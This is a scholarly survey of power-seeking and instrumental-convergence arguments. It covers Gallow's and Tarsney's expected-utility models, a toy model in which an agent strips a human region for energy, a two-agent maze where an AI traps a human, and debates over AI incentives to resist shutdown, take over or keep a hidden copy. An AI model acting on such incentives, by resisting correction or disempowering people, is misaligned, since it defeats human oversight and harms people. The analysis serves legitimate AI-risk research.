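The power-seeking theorems describe agents that collect rewards as they move from state to state, so their conclusions might depend on that setting. Two philosophers have studied a more general case: an agent that maximizes expected utility, may care about anything, and has goals we know nothing about. Both test the pursuit claim by asking what the agent would choose, not only what would be useful to it. Gallow finds that such an agent has no general tendency to pursue most of the things on Bostrom's list. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds an important element of truth in the idea that it would pursue power.

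### Random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia. A function $D$ gives each possible world a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies her desires. A world is a complete history of everything, so Sia can want never to have existed, and a world can satisfy her even if she dies early in it. $D$ also combines all her desires, which matters because, as Thorstad points out, something that helps with one final goal may not serve an agent's goals taken together.

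To represent our ignorance, Gallow draws $D$ at random under three assumptions:

1. We don't expect Sia to like any world more than any other. Call the expected value of every world $\mu$.
2. Each world's value is symmetric around $\mu$. It is as likely to be at least 5 points above $\mu$ as at least 5 points below it.
3. The values are independent. Learning how much she likes one world gives us no information about how much she likes another.

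Now take any one-off decision and any two acts in it, $A$ and $B$. Write $P_A(W)$ for the probability of world $W$ if Sia does $A$. The expected utility of $A$ minus that of $B$ is

$$\sum_W \big(P_A(W)-P_B(W)\big)\big(D(W)-\mu\big).$$

(Subtracting $\mu$ makes no difference, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.) Each term is a fixed number times a random one that is symmetric around zero, and the terms are independent, so their sum is symmetric around zero too. Sia is therefore exactly as likely to prefer $A$ to $B$ as $B$ to $A$, even if $A$ is building a factory and $B$ is watching the clouds.

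With three or more acts, some can be likelier choices than others. Suppose that the values also follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every world. The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

This is $\sigma$ for an act that is certain to lead to one world, $0.71\sigma$ for a coin toss between two worlds, and $0.5\sigma$ for an act equally likely to lead to any of four worlds. If the three acts share no possible worlds, Sia chooses them about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time, matching Gallow's illustration. The certain act's value varies most, so it is more often the best of the three and also more often the worst. Gallow calls this a bias towards acts that leave less to chance.

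The condition that the acts have no worlds in common always holds in what Gallow calls a grand-world decision, where a full description of each world includes what Sia did in it. He also proves that in such a decision, Sia has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of choosing each of $n$ acts, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. If one of three acts has so many possible results that its expected utility is always very close to $\mu$, it is the best only when both of the others fall below $\mu$. Each does so half the time, which gives the 25%.

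The bias towards choices that leave less to chance gives little support to Bostrom's thesis. Gallow thinks that Sia would probably leave more to chance by improving her own mind, because she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards. If she is a new and disruptive presence in the world, staying alive may also leave more to chance than dying. Even the most likely choice can be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion favour round ones, so 500,000,000 is a better guess than 456,034, but it is still unlikely to be right.

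### Choices that lead to further choices

Agents usually gather resources to help with later decisions, so one-off choices are a poor test of instrumental convergence. Gallow considers two ways Sia might handle a sequence of choices. She might pick the best complete plan at the start and stick to it, or predict what she will choose later and work backwards from there.

In one of his examples, Sia is offered a different prize each day. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With five prizes, one plan takes the first prize and the other four wait. If the values of the prizes are independent and have the same distribution, the best prize comes after the first day 80% of the time, and in those cases she waits. The agent that could have candy now or wait for chocolate or a hug faced much the same choice.

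By the same arithmetic, Sia is biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she will soon choose between $a$ and $b$, and can first adopt new desires that would make her choose $a$. If she keeps her desires, she can choose whichever she prefers of "$a$ with my old desires" and "$b$ with my old desires". If she changes them, she gets "$a$ with new desires". Under the same assumptions, the probability that the best of these three worlds is one of the first two is two-thirds. Sia may like or dislike the change itself, but it leaves her with one option instead of two. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, although he didn't assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face and so can't say how often the bias applies.

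Gallow finds no such bias towards the other four items: self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He argues that the bias towards having more choices later need not favour even survival, and illustrates this with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play a round that has a one in six chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. All of her plans begin by pulling the trigger, except the one that takes the safe option at the start.

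We can work this out for a game of at most two rounds, which has five possible endings: Sia stops at once, dies in the first round, stops after the first round, dies in the second, or survives both. If her utilities for these endings are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, she plays at least one round about 64% of the time. She doesn't mind risking her life because the three assumptions give us no reason to expect her to like the endings in which she dies any less than the others.

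The example shows that having more choices isn't the same as staying alive, but it is rather artificial, because the safe option leaves Sia alive with nothing further to decide. Outside games like this, an agent that survives usually has more choices than one that doesn't.

### What the model leaves out

Readers made two objections to an earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, which he posted online in 2023. One commenter objected that none of the decisions in the draft involved anything like gaining resources or improving technology, so it could hardly show that Sia has no bias towards them. The commenter proposed a test in which the state of the world is a list of a thousand numbers and Sia has a million turns to make small changes to them. She can also spend turns on improvements that make her later changes larger or more precise. The commenter thought it clear that most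 random goals would favour making those improvements early.

Gallow replied that he had wanted to prove things about every decision, not one in particular. In the commenter's world, he said, one bias would favour gaining power because more plans begin that way, and another would count against it because those plans are less predictable. He had no idea which would be stronger. The commenter then removed both biases by leaving nothing to chance and keeping the number of available actions the same after an improvement. The commenter added that nearly all the best plans can start in the same way even when the odds between any two complete plans are even.

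A smaller example confirms this and shows what it depends on. A robot controls the temperature of a room for two days, starting at 20 degrees. Each day it can move the temperature up or down by one degree. Or it can spend the first day repairing the heater, and then move the temperature up or down by five degrees instead of one on the second day. There are six plans, and two of them begin with the repair. If the robot's values for the six resulting histories are drawn independently from the same distribution, it starts with the repair a third of the time, no more often than it starts by moving the temperature up.

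Now suppose that half of all possible robots want the room to be as warm as possible and the other half want it as cold as possible. This violates only one of the three assumptions, independence. We still don't expect any temperature to be better than any other, and we should still give even odds on which of two plans a robot prefers if they end at different temperatures. But every robot begins by repairing the heater, because that is the way to reach either 25 or 15 degrees.

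The second objection was to Gallow's third assumption, independence, which several commenters found implausible because similar worlds should have similar values. Someone who loves a particular world will presumably also love one that differs from it only by a single sparrow, but under independence we can't infer anything about how much they value the second world from how much they value the first. The two objections are closely connected, because better tools let an agent move the world further in whatever direction it prefers, and an agent has a preferred direction only if its values vary in some regular way between worlds.

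Gallow answered that he had used the most natural distribution he could think of, given the orthogonality thesis, to read the instrumental convergence thesis charitably. He asked which distribution people have in mind, if not this one, when they claim that most goals favour power. That is a reasonable question, but the orthogonality thesis is only the claim that intelligence doesn't restrict an agent's goals. It doesn't imply that the agent values nearly identical worlds independently. Another commenter thought that any talk of "most goals" was arbitrary, and that the only distribution worth discussing is the one that actual training produces.

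### Keeping a goal and promoting it

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler reject even the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means that an agent's goals require.

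Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no interest in the wall. According to the argument, she was never irrational, because she worked towards the goal for as long as she had it.

In the comments on *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replies that the agent in this example was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew that her decision would prevent it. The paper already addresses this reply. It accepts that it is normally irrational to arrange to lack the means you will need, but makes an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the failure comes only after the agent has given up the goal. The critic answers that means-irrationality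 is the failure to take the necessary means, no matter when that failure comes.

Another commenter puts the difference in symbols. Write $V_0$ for what the agent values now, $V_t$ for what it will value at time $t$, and $s_t$ for the state of the world at that time. The agent might maximize the expected value of either

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t) \quad\text{or}\quad \sum_t V_t(s_t).$$

An agent of the first kind judges the future by its present values, so losing a goal usually looks bad to it. An agent of the second kind judges each moment by the values it will have then, so it has no reason to protect its present goal and would switch to one that is very easy to satisfy. Sia is of the first kind, as are the optimal agents in the power-seeking theorems, so the timing problem doesn't affect results about them. It does show that whether an agent preserves its goal depends on how it evaluates its future,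 and not just on its having a goal. Southan accepts in the comments that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that AI systems may well keep their goals for other reasons, but he claims that instrumental rationality alone doesn't require it.

The idea that power "promotes" most goals has a similar gap. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and considers probabilistic and fit-based accounts from the philosophical literature. Tarsney lists him among the sceptics about instrumental convergence.

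On a probabilistic account, whether an act promotes a goal depends on what the act is compared with. Suppose an agent wants to compute a million digits of pi by midnight. It has an 80% chance of succeeding if it starts now, 60% if it first goes out to buy a second computer, and 0% if it does nothing. Buying the computer makes success more likely than doing nothing would, but less likely than starting now would. Gallow and Tarsney both avoid this problem by using expected utility theory, which compares each act with the alternatives the agent actually has.

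### Four definitions of power

Tarsney assumes that his agent maximizes expected utility and calls this a substantive assumption. He is sceptical of the argument that optimization produces such agents and cites Thornley and Bales against it. The agent moves through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. Its utilities for those outcomes come from a probability distribution about which he assumes very little:

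- As in Turner's theorems, swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely they are.
- Every range of possible utility functions has some probability.
- The agent is almost certain to prefer some outcome to another.

Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities are independent. He calls an agent of this sort, which picks at random when two options tie, a random agent.

Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries over outcomes. He then specifies four ways in which one option can give an agent more power than another. Power in one of these senses is a convergent goal if random agents favour the more powerful option under every distribution that meets his conditions. The convergence is weak if they are at least as likely to choose that option as the other, strict if they are more likely to, and absolute if they choose it with probability 1.

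| Sense of power | The more powerful option offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | every lottery the other offers, and more | strict |
| Interiority | every lottery the other offers, with room to shift the odds in any direction | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | the same as inclusion, after swapping some outcomes | weak |
| Permuted interiority | the same as interiority, after swapping some outcomes | strict |

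Suppose a traveller can choose between a ticket good only for Oslo and a ticket good for Oslo or Paris. The second has more power by inclusion, because it offers everything the first does and more. If no agent is indifferent between the two cities, half of random agents prefer Paris to Oslo and take the second ticket. The other half can get to Oslo with either ticket, so they toss a coin. Agents therefore choose the more powerful ticket 75% of the time.

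For interiority, imagine a ticket that sends the traveller to one of the three cities at random, and a better one that lets them raise the chance of any one city to 40%, leaving 30% for each of the others. Everyone who prefers one city to another gains from the better ticket, so a random agent takes it with probability 1 and would even run some risk to get it. If a traveller gives their favourite city a utility of 1, the next 0.5 and the last 0, the random ticket is worth 0.5 and the better one 0.55. To get the better ticket, they would accept up to a 9% chance of being sent to their least favourite city instead.

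Permuted inclusion is more flexible, and Tarsney shows what that costs. The first option is a single lottery that gives Oslo a probability of 1/2, Paris 1/3 and Rome 1/6. The second is a choice between two lotteries:

- Oslo 1/3, Paris 1/2, Rome 1/6
- Oslo 1/6, Paris 2/3, Rome 1/6

The second option contains two lotteries, one of which is the first option with Oslo and Paris swapped. The other lottery is useful only to people who prefer Paris to Oslo, and they would have taken the second option anyway. Everyone who prefers Oslo takes the first option, so the two options are equally likely to be chosen.

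Permuted interiority fixes this by requiring some slack in every direction. Suppose a traveller's first option gives a 50% chance of Oslo, 30% of Paris and 20% of Rome. The second gives Oslo 20%, Paris 30% and Rome 50%, but lets the traveller move five percentage points from any city to any other. Someone who much prefers Oslo to Rome still takes the first. Someone who only slightly prefers Oslo to Rome, but feels strongly about Paris, takes the second, because moving five points to or from Paris is worth more to them than the better odds of Oslo. If the three utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the second option is better with probability 5/9.

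Tarsney argues that the first two senses of power cover several items on the usual lists of instrumental goals. A destroyed agent's only option is to do nothing. If doing nothing while alive would have given it the same lottery, then surviving gives it more power by inclusion. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it. All-purpose resources such as money or computing power may help with whatever the agent wants, which would give it more power in the sense of interiority.

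He admits these cases are idealized. Most real choices close off some possibilities while keeping others open, so options rarely stand in either of the first two relations. He defends the results by comparing them with the theorem that free information never harms an expected utility maximizer, which is useful even though information is rarely free. The comparison is fair, but it means the theorems leave out the costs Gallow emphasizes with his example of becoming a billionaire.

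### Why no ranking covers every choice

Since the four relations leave many pairs of options unranked, it would be helpful to have a single measure of power that ranked all of them and still predicted what random agents tend to choose. Tarsney proves that no such ranking exists. With three outcomes, his proof compares these two options:

- **Remove.** The agent rules out one outcome, and the other two each get a probability of 1/2.
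- **Favour.** The agent raises the probability of one outcome to 3/5, and the other two each get 1/5.

An agent that is easy to please has utilities of 0, 1 and 1. Removing the bad outcome guarantees it a utility of 1, while favouring one of the good outcomes gives it an expected utility of 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. An agent that is hard to please has utilities of 1, 0 and 0. Removing a bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1/2, while favouring the good one gives it 3/5.

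| Utilities | Remove | Favour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 | Remove |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 | Favour |

Nearly all random agents will choose to remove an outcome if nearly all of them are easy to please, and to favour one if nearly all are hard to please. Both populations meet Tarsney's conditions as long as a few agents have other utilities. Any complete ranking of the two options, including a tie, is therefore wrong about at least one of these populations.

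Tarsney mentions a natural candidate for such a ranking. It scores each option by the highest probability the agent can give a set of outcomes, averaged over every set, including the empty set and the full one. Removing scores 0.69 and favouring 0.65, so removing counts as more powerful, yet hard-to-please agents choose favouring.

We can predict the choice if we know more about the goals. If the best outcome has a utility of 1, the worst 0 and the middle one $m$, then removing the worst outcome has an expected utility of $(1+m)/2$ and favouring the best has $3/5 + m/5$. Removal is therefore better when $m$ is above 1/3. If $m$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, two thirds of agents will remove the worst outcome. Turner's POWER can rank every state because it averages over a particular distribution of rewards, and a different distribution can give a different ranking.

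### Near-absolute power

The gaps in the ranking matter less for an agent that might gain almost complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer can do better, because it can get the outcome it most prefers. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, since small changes in the probabilities the agent can achieve change its expected utility only slightly.

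Suppose an agent could gain the ability to bring about any outcome with a probability of at least 99%. If its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0, that ability is worth at least 0.99. If a failed attempt to gain it leads to the worst outcome, an agent that expects 0.3 from not trying should try if its chance of success is a little above 30%, while an agent that expects 0.95 would need a chance of about 96%. This is why Tarsney makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases where seeking power requires large sacrifices. He also thinks the result would be much less informative in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power and pursuing power rules out things like a quiet private life.

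The result also depends on what counts as an outcome. Once Sia has taken control of everything, she can no longer bring about a history in which she never took control. If she cares whether she took control, even complete control over the future doesn't give her everything she might want. Tarsney accepts that absolute power may be impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough.

### Why the verdicts differ

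The two sets of theorems are compatible because they start from different assumptions about goals. Suppose Sia likes two of the worlds A, B and C equally and hates the other, but we don't know which one she hates. One act leads to A for certain, and another is a coin toss between B and C. She prefers the certain act if she likes A, which has a two-in-three chance. If she likes only one world, there is a two-in-three chance that she prefers the coin toss. Gallow's symmetry assumption excludes both cases, and his even odds depend on excluding them. Tarsney allows both, so he can't rank every pair of options.

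The larger difference is whether an agent values a result equally regardless of which act led to it. In the ticket examples, Paris is worth the same to the traveller whichever ticket they used. In Gallow's grand-world decisions, "Paris with the first ticket" and "Paris with the second ticket" are different worlds, and how much Sia likes one doesn't indicate how much she likes the other. No two acts then share an outcome, so one act can never have more power than another because its possible outcomes include all of the other's.

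The ticket that lets the traveller raise any city's chance to 40% shows how much the definition of outcomes matters. With Tarsney's outcomes, every random agent that prefers some cities to others takes it. If we treat the same city reached with different tickets as different worlds, and give all six worlds independent values drawn from the same normal distribution, only about 54% of agents take it. The ticket still gives the agent as much control as before, but in most cases its choice now depends on the random values it attaches to the two tickets.

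Tarsney considers agents that care about their own actions as well as the results. He suggests that if we know nothing about their goals, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so on balance they might still choose power more often. The 54% figure is consistent with this, but a bias that small is little help in predicting what any one agent will do. Tarsney's reply to this sort of worry is that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough to be concerned about. That is true, but Gallow's even odds apply to a choice between two given acts. When Sia has many alternatives, the chance of Sia picking any particular one can be very small.

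Tarsney's treatment of outcomes seems closer to the AI systems that people worry about. An agent that wants a warm room will usually care much more about the temperature than about which switch it used, and such an agent has a reason to repair the heater. However, someone could train a system to care about how it gets its results, and neither set of theorems covers the effects of training. Gallow grants random desires for the sake of argument, and Tarsney says he has given no reason to think the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

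## From keeping options open to disempowering people

The catastrophic pursuit claim is about what AI systems would do to people, but Turner's theorems involve a single agent with no people in its environment. In them, "power" means being able to achieve many goals, whether or not that involves controlling anyone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's earlier model comes closer to the claim because it has separate regions and resources for the agent to take.

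### When an agent strips a region

An agent that is indifferent to a region loses nothing by gathering resources there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove a condition under which it must gather them to act optimally. Let $u$ be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without any new resources from this one. Suppose it can gather resources here with no lasting loss, using only resources that its plans elsewhere leave idle, and that the gathered resources would let it get more than $u$ elsewhere. Then every optimal strategy includes at least one action that yields resources in this region.

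Their example is a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, which stands for disorder. Burning a 0 or a 1 permanently turns it into an X and gives the agent one unit of energy. Spending a unit of energy flips a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose people live in a region of four bits that the agent is indifferent to, and there are six 0s elsewhere. If the agent leaves the region alone, the best it can do is burn three of the 0s to turn the other three into 1s. If it also burns the region's four bits, it needs to burn only one of the 0s and can turn the other five into 1s, so it strips the region completely.

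A powerful AI would have reason to take our matter and energy even if the universe has far more elsewhere, though people often argue otherwise. In the example, the agent could still get two extra 1s from the human bits if there were six thousand 0s elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point with real quantities. A square metre of land receives roughly $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds about $10^8$ joules of chemical energy. This energy is still useful to the agent when there is more in the asteroid belt, so the agent will leave it only if taking it would use more resources than it yields.

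The agent doesn't have to be completely indifferent. If the state of the region can change its utility by at most $\Delta$, it still takes resources there whenever they raise its utility from elsewhere above $u + \Delta$. Suppose the four human bits are all 1s, and the agent gives each of them a weight of $w$, compared with 1 for a bit elsewhere. Then $\Delta = 4w$, and the agent strips the region if

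$$5 > 3 + 4w,$$

which means if $w$ is below one half. If $w$ is above one half, it leaves the region alone, however large the rest of the universe is.

But caring more doesn't help if the agent cares about the wrong thing. Suppose two of the human bits are 0s and people want them to stay that way. As long as the agent gives the region any weight, it will leave at most one 0 there and burn or flip the rest.

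### Which assumptions do the work

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the results plausible but unsurprising, because we already knew that an agent with no concern for humanity wouldn't treat it well. He compares this to his own indifference to the welfare of coffee beans, which he grinds to powder every morning. The argument for catastrophe was supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including those that do care about people.

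Thorstad also points out that the agent's designers would presumably set the weights. If they gave the human region a large weight, resources would flow into it. In the toy universe, this works if people want 1s and fails if they want to keep their 0s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that real life is like the second case, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. That may be true, but Thorstad is right that none of their theorems supports it. This assumption is the informal claim that developers will struggle to give AI systems the right goals, and most of the danger in the model comes from it.

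Other ways out require changing how the agent decides. Designers could cap its utility, make it risk-averse, or have it ignore any action that people would probably judge catastrophic. The last rule would work only as well as the agent predicts those judgments. Still, Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't try to show that such measures would fail, and they recommend research on agents that don't maximize.

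Some of the assumptions are less obvious. The agent acts in every region at every step, so working on Earth never delays its plans elsewhere. In Gallow's example, by contrast, hoarding resources would delay the delivery of the quart of milk. People can protect themselves only by making the agent use up many of its own resources to take those in their region, but the theorem assumes that it can take them with no lasting loss. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an AI would trade with people as long as trade brought in more resources than force. They think this protects people only while the AI isn't much more powerful than the whole human race.

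The theorem's conclusion is also weaker than the example suggests. An agent could take "at least one action that yields resources" by putting a solar panel in an empty desert. The agent in the example takes everything because everything there is fuel and it can always use more fuel.

The model comes close to establishing the catastrophic pursuit claim for an agent that cares too little about people, can gain on balance by taking what they have, and never runs out of uses for it. Its theorem shows more about what an agent would do to people than any other in this literature. The model doesn't show how many capable AI systems would be agents of this kind.

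### Two agents in a maze

Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, explored a related question by computer. They extended POWER to two agents that share a maze of 31 cells. One represents a human and the other a powerful AI that learns much faster than the human does. The procedure has four steps:

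1. Draw a reward function for each agent.
2. Work out the human's best policy before the AI has learned anything.
3. Freeze that policy and work out the AI's best policy against it.
4. Calculate how well each agent does from every pair of starting positions, and average over many draws.

The formula for POWER is the same as for a single agent, except that for the human it uses what the human's frozen policy earns once the AI is following its own policy, rather than the most the human could earn.

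Harris and Suo drew the two agents' reward functions independently, so neither gives any information about the other. Yet positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. The table shows the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all positions.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

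The negative correlations in the first column are puzzling, because agents that can share a cell can't get in each other's way. With short-sighted agents, for example, the human's POWER in one position was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when it stood at a junction, where it had more choices. This happens because the rewards depend on where both agents are. The human in this model has a separate random preference about every place the AI could stand, and a well-placed AI is better able to stand where the AI prefers. Two neighbours who each care only about their own garden also have independent goals, but neither loses anything when the other gets a better lawnmower. The correlations therefore come from an unusual kind of independence, in which the human still cares where the AI stands.

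In the second column, the agents are in real conflict because each can now block the other. Short-sighted agents both lose POWER when they are next to each other, so they share an interest in keeping apart, and the correlation becomes less negative. For far-sighted agents, the correlation becomes more negative. The AI has the most POWER when it can shut the human into a dead-end corridor, and the human has very little POWER in those same positions. Harris and Suo noticed that this pattern appeared fairly abruptly once $\gamma$ rose above about 0.9.

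This illustrates how controlling someone can be useful to an agent that has nothing against them. It supports the usefulness claim but not the pursuit claim. As the glade and the oasis showed, optimal agents don't always go where they have the most POWER, and Harris and Suo don't report how often the AI trapped the human. The human also can't learn to stay out of the corridor, because its policy is frozen.

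In a smaller, nine-cell world without a maze, the correlation rose to zero, meaning no conflict on average, when the two agents had identical rewards in about a fifth of the draws and independent rewards in the rest. The one-fifth figure depends on how Harris and Suo mixed the two cases, but the result counts against the idea that any difference in goals puts agents at odds.

### Resisting shutdown and seeking control

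Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes three objections to the 2021 theorems. One is that they support the wrong step of the argument. The shutdown result helps to answer the claim that we could just switch off an AI that tried to take over, because it suggests that such an AI would resist being switched off. But it gives no reason to think an AI would try to take over in the first place.

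The theorems don't clearly support the earlier step, that an agent that wants to keep its options open has to take as many resources as possible and stop people from interfering. Thorstad, citing Gallow, argues that disempowering people may also close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. He adds that an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The fact that the theorems are about "power" doesn't support the step either. In Turner's sense, an agent seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and an agent that wants to save whales can do that without harming anyone.

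Thorstad grants that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary for avoiding shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly treats people's ability to override an AI system as a disadvantage to that system, whatever its goal. It derives the direction of the incentive without assuming any distribution over goals, which avoids the dispute about which goals are typical. But it concedes that knowing the incentive's direction but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

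The size of the incentive to avoid shutdown matters. If there is a 5% chance that people will override a system, and it would lose 100 units of utility if they did, then removing the threat is worth at most 5 units. Trying to take over the world would require a lot of resources and could easily fail. The system might do better by finishing its task sooner, keeping a hidden copy of itself or behaving so well that nobody wanted to override it. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power does give a reason to expect a strong incentive, but with exceptions for agents that already expect to do well. So an incentive to avoid shutdown leads to the catastrophic pursuit claim only if taking over is feasible and better than all of these alternatives, and no theorem shows that it is.

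### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that a simple change to the environment reverses the shutdown result. The earlier agent had ten alternatives to shutdown and accepted shutdown in one case out of eleven. Now an engineer replaces the shutdown state with a network of a hundred states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it does only something harmless there, such as counting sheep. The highest of the 110 rewards is in Dreamland in 100 cases out of 110, so the agent now goes there 91% of the time.

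Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad choices. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers have an easy way to make them harmless. Or they can object that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them about equally. That seems right, but it means giving up the method of counting permutations, because it counts a hundred nearly identical states as a hundred separate chances to be the best.

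Turner had already discussed a similar worry in *MDPs are not subjective*. If Pac-Man's death by the red ghost is a single state, most reward functions favour survival. If it is instead "5 googolplex" different states that look the same to us, optimal policies would tend to choose death. Turner replies that we aren't free to imagine these extra states. Developers decide what an agent observes and which actions it can send. If the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, those decisions and the rules of the game together determine the MDP. Proposing googolplexes of ghost states therefore means making a false factual claim about what the agent can observe.

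This is a good answer to the charge that the theorems depend on how we choose to draw the diagram, but not to Thorstad's objection, because his engineer actually builds the extra states. On Turner's account, agents in that environment would tend to enter Dreamland.

A better defence of Turner is that the real world is bigger than the ten states. An agent that stays outside Dreamland could run the same sheep-counting program on another computer. If it can get a copy of everything Dreamland offers and much else, the theorem favours staying outside again. Dreamland reverses the result only when it is larger than the alternative, so it may not be the easy fix that Thorstad suggests.

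The other half of his dilemma is more damaging. Imagine two delivery robots that are identical except for what happens after shutdown. One shows a blank screen forever, and the other can choose which of a million numbers its screen displays. If each robot's only goal is to deliver parcels, the numbers are irrelevant and both have the same reason to avoid shutdown. Yet the theorem can give opposite results for the two robots, because it also counts all the reward functions that assign different rewards to different numbers. Turner is right that the MDP is a fact about the agent's design, but the shutdown result depends on how many states that design distinguishes, which can be very different from how many differences matter to the agent's goal.

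### When permuted goals are equally likely

Thorstad's remaining objection concerns the permutations themselves. In his example, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Each room has an entrance and two further states, so there are eight states including the starting point. The agent values them as follows:

| State | Value |
|---|---|
| Shutdown | 3 |
| The two inner states on the left | 2 and 2 |
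| The two inner states on the right | 1 and 1 |
| The start and both entrances | 0 |

This agent shuts down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, a patient agent goes right instead, and if we swap it with one of the 2s, it goes left. An agent that cares only about its long-run average strictly prefers shutdown in about 19% of all the ways of assigning these eight numbers to the states. The theorem leads us to expect this, but the agent in the example acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them.

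The count would still matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements, but Thorstad doubts that this is generally so. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Perhaps different genes and parents could have reversed these values, but he doesn't think it is mere luck that they didn't. Adding the options of blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 means that three quarters of the arrangements favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

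Infants start far from decent values, and most people acquire them with the help of a human brain and upbringing. An AI system has neither, so the comparison can't show that training will work as well. Thorstad goes further and argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. But an agent can understand that something is wrong without being motivated to avoid it. The human example does show that we need to know how an agent gets its values before we can treat permutations of those values as equally likely.

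The same issue arises for the counting argument about schemers, which Turner criticized in 2024. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects that the argument relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should consider possibilities equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them.

The principle has a well-known difficulty, which *counting arguments in ai safety* applies to AI goals. Suppose we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, and ask how likely it is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose the chord's distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from the disc. Each method treats its own set of possibilities as equally likely, so the question has no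 answer until we know how the chord will be drawn.

The same kind of disagreement arises about shutdown. If we give the eleven states equal chances, the probability that the agent accepts shutdown is 1/11. If we split each of the ten states other than shutdown into ten, it falls to 1/101. If we instead divide goals into those that favour shutdown and those that don't, and treat the two kinds as equally likely, it is 1/2.

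Belrose, who defends the essay on scheming, thinks the most plausible way to rescue the counting argument requires two further views. One is that an AI system has a real goal inside it, distinct from its behaviour. The other is the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities only to the most basic facts that explain the outcome. For a trained network, those would presumably be facts about its initial settings and training, and equal probabilities over them needn't give equal probabilities over goals.

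Indifference isn't always a mistake. Suppose a cleaning robot arrives in a new building with eleven rooms that look alike from the corridor. If nothing we know, about its training or anything else, distinguishes them, we should give each room a one in eleven chance of being the one it likes best. But if one door leads to a cupboard where someone will switch the robot off, and the robot can recognize that cupboard, the rooms are no longer interchangeable. The robot may have been through hundreds of shutdowns in training, and its developers will have had views about how it should respond. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely implies that the robot is as likely to prefer the cupboard as any other room.

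Knowing how the robot was trained can raise or lower the probability, even though the number of permutations stays the same. If the developers rewarded the robot for stopping when told to, it is probably more willing to enter the cupboard than the count suggests. If they rewarded it only for clean floors, and it cleaned more of them when it dodged the person coming to switch it off, it may be less willing.

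## Selection theorems and what good performance requires inside an agent

If so much depends on how a system gets its goals, it makes sense to look for theorems about that process, as John Wentworth proposed in his 2021 essay *Selection Theorems*. He asks what kind of system results when natural selection, machine learning or market competition keeps whatever performs well, rather than assuming an agent with a utility function and working out what it would do.

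He calls the answer an agent's type signature, a term from programming. It describes the agent's main parts, such as goals and a model of the world, how those parts connect with each other and with the environment, and how they relate to the neurons or computer chips that make up the agent.

One of his examples is that organisms that never move don't usually develop brains. Turning this into a theorem would mean specifying the candidates (possible nervous systems), the pressure (natural selection), the environments (those where an organism stays in one place) and the resulting structure (no brain). The theorem could show what all the best performers have in common, without following selection generation by generation. We'd then expect to find the same feature wherever selection produces nearly optimal performers.

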